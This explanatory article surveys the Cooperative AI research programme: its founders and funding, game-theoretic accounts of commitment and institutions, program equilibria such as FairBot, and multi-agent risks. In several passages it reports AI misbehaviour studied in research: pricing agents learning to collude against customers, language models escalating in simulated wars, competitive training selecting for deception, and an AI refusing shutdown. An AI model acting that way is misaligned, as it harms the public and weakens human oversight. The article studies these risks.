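# Why AI Cooperation Must Be Deliberately Built: The Case Made by the Cooperative AI Foundation and DeepMind Researchers

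## Who made the case and what they mean by cooperation

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how AI systems, people and organisations can act together so that each is better off. A group of researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, gave the field its name and research programme in 2020. They argue, roughly, that AI systems can learn to cooperate well with one another and with people, but that someone has to build this ability in, because the systems won't acquire it merely by getting better at other things.

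The founding documents state only part of that outright. The most direct statement is in a 2021 commentary in *Nature*, whose signatories think cooperative intelligence is "unlikely to emerge as a by-product of research on other ...". This wording comes from a summary by one signatory's university, the University of Waterloo (*Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature*, 2021). The claim is about research programmes, and readers have to infer the stronger claim that greater capability alone will not make a system more cooperative. The optimistic half is also mostly implicit. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out the programme, calls the field a "bet" on which research conversations will prove productive, which is weaker than a promise that good cooperation is within reach.

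### A car that wants to change lanes

Dafoe and colleagues call a situation a problem of cooperation when agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. In one of their examples, self-driving car A wants to cross several lanes in busy traffic. Car B would let it in only if A keeps moving and doesn't settle in B's lane. Some invented numbers help explain why this is hard, though only their ranking matters.

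| | A moves along | A lingers in B's lane |
|---|---|---|
| **B makes room** | A gets 2, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets −1 |
| **B closes the gap** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Each car is an *agent*, meaning anything that chooses actions to pursue goals. People and companies can also be agents. Each car acts on behalf of its passenger, who is its *principal*. The numbers are *payoffs*, which measure how good each outcome is for each agent.

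If B makes room, A does better by lingering. B can work this out, so it closes the gap. Neither car can then gain by changing its own choice alone, because B would lose a point by making room for a lingering A, and A gets nothing whatever it does. Game theorists call this an *equilibrium*. Both cars would prefer the outcome in the top-left corner of the table, but neither can bring it about alone.

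More intelligence does not obviously help, because a shrewder B would just foresee the lingering sooner. It might help if the two drivers expected to meet again, since A would then have a reputation to protect, but strangers on a motorway rarely expect that. A needs some way to bind itself to move along. Commitment of this kind is one of the four capabilities around which Dafoe and colleagues organise the field, along with understanding, communication and institutions.

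The lane change is a case of *mixed motives*, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. With *pure common interest*, whatever is better for one agent is better for all, as when two cars meet on an empty road and only need to pass on matching sides. In *pure conflict*, one agent's gain is always the other's loss, so cooperation is impossible. Traffic offers few clear examples of pure conflict, since even two drivers competing for the last parking space both want to avoid a crash.

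Car A also has to serve its own passenger, a separate problem that Dafoe and colleagues call *vertical* coordination. They place most work on AI alignment there, since it tries to make a machine's preferences match what its human intends. *Horizontal* coordination is the problem between the two passengers, or between the cars acting for them. It is the main concern of Cooperative AI, which takes the agents' basic preferences as given. Much of the argument depends on this distinction, because alignment can give each person and machine a single interest without resolving conflicts between one pair and another. Car A lingers because lingering suits its passenger, so both cars could be perfectly faithful to their passengers and still end up in the bottom row.

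A well-aligned car would probably bring some horizontal cooperation with it, since most passengers would want their car to be considerate. But considerate drivers still have to work out who goes first. The definition of cooperation also concerns only the welfare of those taking part, so two cars that let each other through are cooperating even if the queue behind them grows.

### Why they wanted a separate field

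Eight people wrote the 2020 paper. Allan Dafoe worked at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. The other seven were at DeepMind, and one of them, Kate Larson, was also at the University of Waterloo. Graepel and Dafoe presented the work that December at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The organisers' announcement, *Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), called for papers on negotiation, trust, markets and broken commitments. One of the invited speakers was James Fearon, a political scientist.

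Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that research on interacting machines was already decades old, but they criticize where the newest and strongest methods had been applied. The celebrated results were in chess, Go, StarCraft II and two-player poker, which are all two-player games of pure conflict. Such games are unusually tractable because a player can compute, in reasonable time, a strategy that guarantees a certain result against any opponent, so it doesn't need to know who the opponent is. If there are several equilibrium strategies, any of one player's will work against any of the other's.

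None of this holds for cooperation. The two cars on the empty road can both keep left or both keep right, and either convention is a perfectly good equilibrium. But if one car keeps left and the other keeps right, they will collide. A program that has mastered Go has never had to learn how to deal with that problem.

Dafoe and colleagues argue that games of pure conflict are convenient to study but unrepresentative. If two players each choose between two actions, and each ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. With a third player, two of the three can usually gain by working together, if only against the third. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is relatively rare in the real world too. This is plausible, but the count doesn't establish it, because it doesn't measure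 how often people or machines actually meet each kind of game.

They also tried to measure the imbalance in research. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers on multi-agent problems by how the agents' interests relate, then checked which kinds each field cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers (where a system learns by trial and error from rewards), around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work were to work on conflict games, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

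The paper calls the keyword sorting a rough proxy, and the result supports only a comparative claim, since even in machine learning at least 85% of those citations went to something other than conflict games. The work on conflict was also useful, because counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from poker research, later improved performance in mixed-motive settings. The paper notes that by 2020 reinforcement learning was already moving toward cooperative games such as Hanabi and Overcooked. But players in those games share the same interests and have no reason to lie or break a promise, so the games leave out situations where interests partly conflict.

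Real self-driving cars are a more concrete sign that competence in one setting may not carry over to another. Dafoe and colleagues cite cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, even when those drivers only inched forward at a junction.

The group also had a reason to hurry. Much cooperation depends on vocabularies, norms and protocols that earlier agents happened to settle on. If companies deploy AI systems widely before anyone has thought about these conventions, the systems may settle into a poor equilibrium that no agent gains by leaving on its own. Similarly, a country can't change which side of the road it drives on one driver at a time. The group therefore wanted deployed systems to be "forward compatible" with later advances in cooperation. It qualified this argument with "all else equal", which matters because people could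 also lock in a poor standard by imposing it before they know what good cooperation between machines looks like.

### The *Nature* commentary and the game of Diplomacy

The commentary, *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*, appeared in May 2021. Dafoe, Graepel, Larson and Yoram Bachrach, who had all co-written the 2020 paper, wrote it with Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

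They made the case more urgently and to a wider audience. They argued that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms already deal with billions of people but have little understanding of them. According to the University of Waterloo, the signatories feared that systems that engage poorly with humans, on roads or in financial markets, could fail to deliver their benefits and disastrously disrupt personal and social relationships. They wanted AI researchers to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians and economists.

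Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the commentary in a personal capacity for the *Alignment Newsletter*, sorted its agenda into cooperation between AI systems, between AI and people, and between people with AI's help. The games Hanabi and Diplomacy are examples of the first, and machine translation that lets two strangers talk is an example of the third.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private and then write down their moves in secret. It suits the programme because a player can rarely get far without allies, yet the rules do not enforce promises, so only self-interest holds allies to their word. Dafoe and colleagues had already pointed to alliance politics in 2020 as a mixed-motive setting in which problems of trust and commitment arise. *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, DeepMind's later account of its own experiments, also stresses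 alliance building. DeepMind's agents cooperated better when they could negotiate, and sanctions for broken promises helped to keep them honest.

In November 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a system that played Diplomacy against people. It combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. It inferred the other players' beliefs and intentions from their messages, and wrote messages to further its plans. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

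The format seems to have helped Cicero. *On the Diplomacy AI*, a commentary that relies largely on one sample game, attributes part of the advantage to anonymous, one-off matches, in which Cicero could let a betrayal pass without retaliating, and to human opponents who had not adjusted to playing a machine. Cicero is therefore fairly limited evidence for the larger claim. Its engineers set out to build negotiating skill and succeeded with 2022 technology, which supports the view that such skill is achievable. But the score measured Cicero's own success, which in Diplomacy comes at the other players' expense.

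Shah agreed that the commentary's goals were good but was less sure of its method. The signatories favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Shah could imagine that it would be better to train a large language model first, then use human judgements to fine-tune it toward cooperation. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people bargain, keep promises and fall out, so they might gain some cooperative skill from general training. The thesis that this skill has to be built deliberately would then need qualifying.

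### The Foundation and its money

The commentary also announced a charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, to fund the research. According to an early page on its website, the foundation started with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. The nonprofit changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, and is now called Macroscopic Ventures.

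The same early page lists five prospective trustees: Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield, Ruairi Donnelly and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. OpenCharities' *COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* shows that Dafoe and Hadfield became trustees on 30 June 2021. Hadfield now chairs the board. A later list from the Cooperative AI Foundation includes Horvitz but neither Amodei nor Donnelly.

The first major grant was $500,000 for a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University under Vincent Conitzer, who had helped organise the 2020 workshop. The Swiss funder added $3 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*. The laboratory's task is to develop a game theory for advanced, autonomous AI agents.

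Some of the Cooperative AI Foundation's later grants directly address whether cooperation has to be built. The Foundation gave €172,000 to Wolfram Barfuss at the University of Bonn to study when agents learn to cooperate without the designer's explicit intent. It gave $293,574 to Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington to study how cooperative norms emerge among self-interested AI agents. Either project could produce evidence against the simple form of the thesis. The Foundation also gave $450,000 for a study of negotiation and cooperation in large language models, the kind of system Shah had in mind.

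These are modest sums by the standards of AI research; the charity's total spending in 2024 was about £1.7 million. On 11 June 2026, the Foundation, Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced a larger joint fund of up to $10 million, with support from Google.org. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) justifies the fund on the grounds that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation, while millions of agents from different organisations will soon negotiate and trade with one another. The money is for realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, the identity and reputation infrastructure that agents rely on, and oversight methods.

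Since 2020, the emphasis has moved from the potential benefits of cooperation to the dangers of agents interacting, which the Foundation addressed in its 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The claim has also become more careful. In the call for proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the funders expect market forces to solve some of the problems but not others, and they intend to fund work on those left unsolved. Individual grants are up to $1 million. Applications closed in August and decisions were due in autumn 2026, but as of 26 October the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog* listed no awards.

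## What agents need in order to cooperate

Dafoe and colleagues use two-player games to explain four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. In each game, the players, Row and Column, each choose between two actions at the same time. The table lists their payoffs in pairs, with Row's first.

| Game | Both A | Row A, Column B | Row B, Column A | Both B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
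| **One-sided assurance** (A: problem A, B: problem B) | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| **Stag Hunt** (A: stag, B: hare) | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |
| **Chicken** (A: swerve, B: straight) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** (A: cooperate, B: defect) | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

In all four games both players get 1 if both choose A. What differs is the obstacle that keeps them from doing so.

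### Understanding

In the one-sided assurance game, two researchers, Row and Column, each pick a problem to work on. Column prefers problem A whatever Row does. Row doesn't mind which problem it is, as long as they work on it together. If Row knows what Column wants, Row picks A and both do as well as they can.

Now suppose Row doesn't know, and thinks Column will pick A with probability q. Problem A is then worth q − 0.1(1 − q) to Row and problem B is worth 1 − q, so Row should pick A only if q is above 11/21, or about 52%. If q is slightly lower, Row picks B, works alone and gets nothing, while Column gets 0.5 instead of 1. Row's choice was reasonable given its beliefs, but it would have picked A if it had known one more fact about Column.

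People's preferences can be hard to learn. People often can't state them fully, and when interests conflict they may have reasons to misstate them. Sometimes an action, such as earning a good grade in a gruelling course, is more informative than a statement because it would take too much effort to fake.

### Communication

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or hunt hares alone. Each knows the other's payoffs exactly, but they can't work out what to do from the payoffs alone because the game has two equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. If one hunter expects the other to hunt stag with probability p, the expected payoff is p − 1.2(1 − p) for hunting stag and 0 for hunting hare. Hunting stag is better only if p is above 6/11, about 55%. If each hunter thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, both will hunt hare.

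The hunters can solve this problem by talking. If Row announces "stag" and Column believes it, Column's best reply is stag, which makes stag the best choice for Row too. Row has no reason to lie, because a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the other hunter does. But the hunters need a shared vocabulary, which people learn in their early years and machines from different makers may lack.

Communication helps less in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head toward each other, and each wants to go straight while the other swerves. Going straight is the better choice if a driver thinks the other is more than 50% likely to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to announce "I'm going straight", but each also has a reason to disbelieve the other's announcement or pretend not to have heard it, so they can still crash however long they talk.

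A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window is more convincing. The other driver now gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so they swerve. This works well if exactly one driver does it.

### Commitment

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects gets 1.5 instead of 1 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of −0.5 if the other defects. So both defect and get 0. More information wouldn't help, because they already know everything about the game. Promises don't help either, because a player who completely believes the other's promise to cooperate still does better by defecting.

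If Row can commit to cooperating *if and only if* Column does, Column will get 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. Row then gets 1 instead of 0, which is reason enough to make the commitment, and only one of the players has to make it. If Row instead committed to cooperating unconditionally, Column would defect and Row would get −0.5. Car A in the lane-change example needs a conditional commitment.

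Such *conditional commitments* are hard for one party to make alone, because they bind it to a pattern of behaviour and not just a single act. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that most conditional commitments in use need several parties' consent, as legal contracts do. One exception they give is an agreement among US states, in which each state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough others have done the same. Shops also make conditional commitments when they offer to match any competitor's price. As *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes, such clauses can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice, in which case the sellers cooperate at their customers' expense.

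Promises are usually binding because of something outside the person who makes them, such as a reputation they would hate to lose, a third party with the power to decide for them, or a court. Software adds newer devices, including self-executing contracts and tamper-proof recordings from a car's sensors.

### Institutions

When players can't make binding commitments, *institutions* may be able to change the game. The term broadly covers conventions, norms and formal rules. One simple way to support them is to have the same players meet again.

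Suppose Row and Column play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each values the next round at δ times the present one. Both cooperate until someone defects, and after that both defect forever. A player who always cooperates gets

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 1.5 and then nothing, while continued cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if δ is at least 1/3. The discount factor δ covers both impatience and the chance that there won't be a next round. This threshold is easy to meet for neighbours or regular trading partners but hard for strangers on a motorway.

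Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Defecting every time remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, so each must also expect the other to return cooperation. If players punish a defection by never cooperating again, a single misread move ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, allows cooperation to resume after a defection. Dafoe and colleagues also value it because the other player can easily work out what it will do.

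Formal rules can change the payoffs directly. A fine of more than 0.5 for defecting would make cooperation the better choice even in a single round. But someone has to detect defection and collect the fine, and someone has to agree to give them that power. The political scientist James Fearon conjectures that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

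### Why more intelligence need not help

The calculation for repeated play assumed that another round was always possible. If both players instead know they will play exactly ten rounds, both will defect in the tenth, because there is no later round for their choice to affect. Since defection in round ten is then certain whatever they do in round nine, they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to every earlier round. Two players who reason flawlessly therefore get 0 each over the whole game, while two who naively cooperated would get 10 each.

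Each step back from the final round needs another layer of mutual knowledge. Row has to know how long the game is, know that Column knows it, know that Column knows that Row knows it, and so on. Dafoe and colleagues note that cooperation unravels completely if and only if there are at least as many layers as rounds, so players who think less far ahead can do better. There is some evidence of a similar effect in people, who sometimes gave more to a common pot in experiments when they had to decide quickly.

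Intelligence can still help players cooperate. A cleverer Row would have guessed Column's preferences in the first game, and two clever players who foresaw the unravelling would look for a binding promise before round one. But they can only make that promise if they have some means of binding themselves, so good reasoning is not enough by itself.

### A designed economy for AI agents

Many of the mechanisms AI agents would need to make binding promises don't exist yet. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes some. Joel Leibo co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 one.

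DeepMind researchers expect AI agents to trade with one another at a scale and speed that people can't supervise directly. They call the resulting linked digital markets a *sandbox economy*, and focus mainly on its permeability, meaning how much it and the human economy can affect each other. They think that, by default, such an economy will arise by accident and be highly permeable. A failure like the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs are thought to have triggered a sudden market collapse, could then spread to the human economy, so they would rather people designed the markets first.

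In one of their examples, two personal assistants try to book the same accommodation for the same date. Each has a budget in a virtual currency. The assistant whose user cares less about the booking can give it up in return for payment, then spend the money on something its user cares about more. This trade suits both users, although their interests at first seemed entirely opposed.

To make such trades fair, the proposal uses an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user starts with the same amount of currency, and agents bid for shared resources such as computing power. The result should pass an "envy test", meaning that no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover money to their own. The paper also discusses "mission economies", which would direct agent markets toward public goals such as dealing with climate change.

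The proposal's reputation system is the part closest to the repeated game. A marketplace could give a seller's agent a cryptographically signed certificate that it has completed its past transactions. A later buyer can check the signature, and will trust the certificate if it trusts the marketplace. An agent that cheats a stranger would then lose business with other strangers, so a one-off encounter starts to resemble a repeated one. Regulators could revoke certificates. Since one person might create thousands of fake agents to claim extra budgets, the system may also need proof that each account belongs to a different person.

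Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't make agents equally skilled, so a more capable agent may still bid better. They also acknowledge that the auction leaves out anyone who has no agent or doesn't want one. The market idea does work on a small scale. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes agents that bid for a part in a task and divide the labour without a central controller. A harder problem is that no single company or government controls how permeable the economy is, so people would have to cooperate on a large scale to build the institutions that solve smaller cooperation problems.

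### Programs that can read each other

In the cases so far, no player could see another's inner workings, which is roughly true of people too. AI systems might be able to see each other's, and this is the best reason to think they will cooperate without anyone's deliberate help.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, thinks it likely that AI systems will coordinate much more easily and on a larger scale than people do. For example, they might merge into a single agent whose utility function (its numerical ranking of outcomes) combines theirs. This would remove any Prisoner's Dilemma between them, since only one player would remain. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, describe two other ways AIs might cooperate before explaining their doubts. An AI could let its counterpart inspect copies of it until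 the counterpart understands its commitments, or two AIs could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

If any of this works, capable systems could make conditional commitments at will, and the problem Cooperative AI research is trying to solve would soon be solved without it.

The idea has a precise version. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered players who each submit a computer program to play on their behalf. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that another program can read. Let both players submit this one for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

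*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 1. If Column switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, Row's program defects, and Column gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. It produces cooperation in a single round without relying on reputation or a court.

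Cooperating only with programs whose code is identical is very fragile. Andrew Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that adding one irrelevant comment to the code is enough to make the programs defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for a program that would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Simulating the opponent fails because the opponent is simulating too, so neither program ever finishes. Their alternative, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

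It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic:

1. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If there is a proof of P, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate. So if P is provable, P is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the code alone, so the formal system in which the FairBots search can prove it.
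4. Löb's theorem says that whenever such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself.

So the proof exists, and with enough time to search, both programs find it and cooperate. This works even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect while tricking FairBot into cooperating.

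FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues count this as a flaw, and their improved program, PrudentBot, defects against such an opponent. With the payoffs above, defecting earns PrudentBot 1.5 instead of 1 but lowers the pair's total from 2 to 1. So even here the skill is rather narrow, because PrudentBot cooperates only when it needs to and otherwise takes advantage of its opponent.

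### What reading the code leaves open

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". They thought the most artificial part of their setup was the perfectly reliable exchange of source code. An agent needs to know that the program it has read is the one that will make its opponent's move.

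Reading code also works poorly for trained systems, because their behaviour depends on enormous numbers of learned weights. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) observes that the hope of AIs reading each other's code dates from a time when people expected AI to have an elegant, legible design. Greater complexity doesn't guarantee understanding of a simpler system, since humans have billions of neurons and still mostly fail to understand a worm with 302. Even if an AI's code were perfectly readable, inspecting it could miss changes the AI had already made to its surroundings. The post suggests that AIs might jointly build a much more powerful arbitrator to check their intentions, or rely on chains of trust in which A vouches for B and B for C. Both would take resources, and the arbitrator might take more than the agreements are worth.

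An opaque system can write a short program to play for it, so that the other side can read the rule it will follow. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies this arrangement with language models. The other side still needs assurance that the program really controls the money or the car, which would probably have to come from an institution.

Very capable systems might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to verify, since they would gain from the deals this made possible. Clifton and colleagues worry that, before then, systems could be able to start a destructive conflict but not to inspect a rival, and that a system in a close race might not spend time on becoming transparent. Safety measures that help with vertical coordination might also make horizontal coordination harder. Dai points out that an AI that allows people to shut it down could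 hardly merge with one that doesn't.

Even if verification works perfectly, there are too many equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any payoffs the players' strategies can produce, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 0. So the programs could also sustain an arrangement in which Column always cooperates and Row cooperates only half the time. Row would average 1.25 and Column 0.25, and Column would still do worse by backing out.

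The mathematics does not favour the equal split over this one. Merging leaves the same question open, because the two sides have to decide how much weight each utility function gets. Barasz and colleagues left bargaining as an open problem, and remarked that it is harder to imagine three mutually transparent agents agreeing on how to divide a prize. Even predicting what transparent programs will do is difficult. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) presents pairs of programs that cooperate when one would expect them to defect, and others that defect when one would expect them to cooperate.

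The unequal split also shows how commitment can become a threat. If Row first publishes a program that defects unless Column accepts 0.25, Column's best reply is to accept. But Column can anticipate this and may publish the same demand of Row at the same moment. Both programs then defect and both players get 0, as when both drivers in Chicken throw out their steering wheels. Better verification wouldn't have prevented this, because each side had to commit before knowing the other's commitment. Clifton and colleagues add that making commitments somewhat more credible could increase the losses from conflict by encouraging agents to make threats more often.

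They do see ways to reduce the danger. Agents could attach a fallback to each commitment, so that if their demands are incompatible, they bargain a second time, and a third if that fails. The fallback is useful only if both sides have adopted it by the time their demands conflict, so designers have reason to agree on one early.

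## How cooperation fails, and when it harms others

Agents may be able to cooperate and still fail to, or they may cooperate in ways that hurt other people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by cause. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation led its 44 authors, who came from universities, nonprofits and companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Among them were Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper. The group notes that authorship doesn't mean endorsing every claim, so the report is better read as a survey than as a joint position.

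The group left out risks that a single AI system would pose in much the same way, and kept mainly to technical questions. It also admits that it almost entirely neglected the benefits of multi-agent systems, such as help with coordination and a wider spread of AI's gains, so the report can't show whether such systems do more good than harm. The report's thirteen case studies consist of three historical examples, seven results from earlier research and three new experiments. According to *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 announcement, most of the dangers had not yet emerged.

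### Miscoordination and conflict

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents that share a goal fail to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues tested for it in a simulation where an ambulance approaches two cars from behind on a two-lane road. They further trained one copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, described each scene, and each driver model chose a move, such as changing to the right lane. They counted a run as a failure if the two moves blocked the ambulance.

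The specialised drivers failed in 31 of 40 runs, while pairs of ordinary GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40. The experimenters had trained the specialised drivers to move in opposite directions, so a high failure rate was likely. Two copies of one ordinary model probably tend to choose alike, which may be enough for them to coordinate. They could lose this advantage when companies adapt them to different markets.

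Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems improve, because agents that share a goal can tell each other their plans. The remaining failures would mostly occur when agents must decide in a split second or can't communicate. But when agents' goals clash with each other or with what society wants, more capable agents might make the outcome worse. Such conflicts challenge the view that cooperation will come with general capability more than miscoordination does.

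*Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. The term covers any outcome the agents could have improved for at least one of them without making another worse off, so it includes overfishing and lawsuits as well as wars. Hammond and colleagues give a military example, an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models controlled eight simulated nations. All five models tested escalated in some way, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. This is a good reason to keep such models away from military decisions, but the experiment doesn't show why they escalated. The cause may have been the nations' competing interests or the many texts about war in the models' training data.

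### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

*Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, such as between firms that should compete. In the best-known AI case, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple pricing programs compete in simulated markets (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*). In the basic version, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and they set their prices at the same time each round. If each firm considers only the current round, the equilibrium price is about 1.473. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.925.

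The programs used *Q-learning*, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table with a row for every pair of prices the firms might have charged last time, and a column for every price it might charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table had 225 rows and 15 columns. Each cell held an estimate, Q, of the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After charging price a in situation s, earning profit π and arriving in situation s′, the program updated one cell:

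new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in s′].

Here α, set at 0.15, controls how much each experience changes the estimate, and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight given to the next round. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random.

Nobody told the programs to collude, and they couldn't communicate, but after hundreds of thousands of rounds they settled on prices well above the competitive level and captured about 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would have earned. Collusion weakened with three or four firms but remained substantial. Such collusion would be hard to address under competition law, which typically targets explicit agreements.

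High prices alone might mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then returned to their old level. The researchers interpreted this response as the kind of punishment that can sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. Prices were again high, on average two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and the programs reacted to a price cut in the same way. But when the researchers forced one program to raise its price, the other usually responded with a cut too, which would make little sense in a cartel. They also calculated that a program using the best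 strategy for undercutting its partner would have earned 17.5% more profit on average. The programs kept prices high because they never found this better strategy, not because punishment made undercutting unprofitable.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched off learning and paired programs from different sessions, prices fell to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. Each program had learned something that worked only with its own partner, rather than a general skill at cooperating. Customers pay the higher price whichever of these the programs have learned. A regulator that made one firm change its software might stop the collusion only temporarily. When Calvano and colleagues had earlier rematched programs with learning left on, profits collapsed at first, but the new pairs partly learned to collude again.

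Collusion is harder to judge in real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Hammond and colleagues cite an investigation of German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of collusion, although margins alone can't show what the software had learned.

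### Why capable agents can fail as a group

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something another doesn't
- network effects, where small changes in a network have large consequences
- selection pressures, which favour some traits in agents over others
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other
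- commitment and trust problems
- emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has
- multi-agent security, meaning new kinds of attack on or by groups of agents

A hypothetical sale illustrates the effect of *information asymmetries*. A seller's agent offers an item that is worth nothing to the seller and between 0 and 100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. Only the buyer's agent knows the value. At a price p, the chance of a sale is 1 − p/100, so the seller earns p(1 − p/100) on average.

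| Price | Chance of a sale | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

A naive agent might ask for 20, while a cleverer one will work out that 50 earns the most. That price serves its principal better, but half of all sales fall through, and buyer and seller together gain less. The buyer can't solve the problem by claiming a low value, because every buyer would say the same. Hammond and colleagues conclude that general advances in AI may not fix such failures by default, because the failures come from the agents' incentives and not from a lack of ability.

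*Selection pressures* come from training and from developers' and users' choices about which agents to keep. Which agents survive depends largely on how success is measured. Suppose a negotiating agent can accept a deal that gives each side 10 points, or push for one that gives its own side 6 and the other side 1. A developer who counts the points an agent earns will favour agents that take the first deal, while one who ranks agents by how far they beat their opponents will favour those that take the second, because it gives them a lead of 5 instead of 0. After many rounds of such ranking, the surviving agents could be very good at securing deals that leave both sides worse off.

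Hammond and colleagues think competitive training could also select for vengefulness, deception and spite, as evolution plausibly did in humans. Agents trained on human writing may pick up common negotiating mistakes, such as assuming that one side's gain must be the other's loss. But training environments that reward cooperation should make agents more cooperative, which is a large part of the case for designing such environments deliberately.

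Problems of *commitment and trust* can cause conflict even when a peaceful deal would suit everyone. One theory of the First World War is that Germany feared a rising Russia, and Russia could not convincingly promise not to expand its influence. AI agents might be able to make convincing promises, but the same ability would make threats more effective. For example, ransomware works better if the hackers can guarantee to restore the victim's data after payment.

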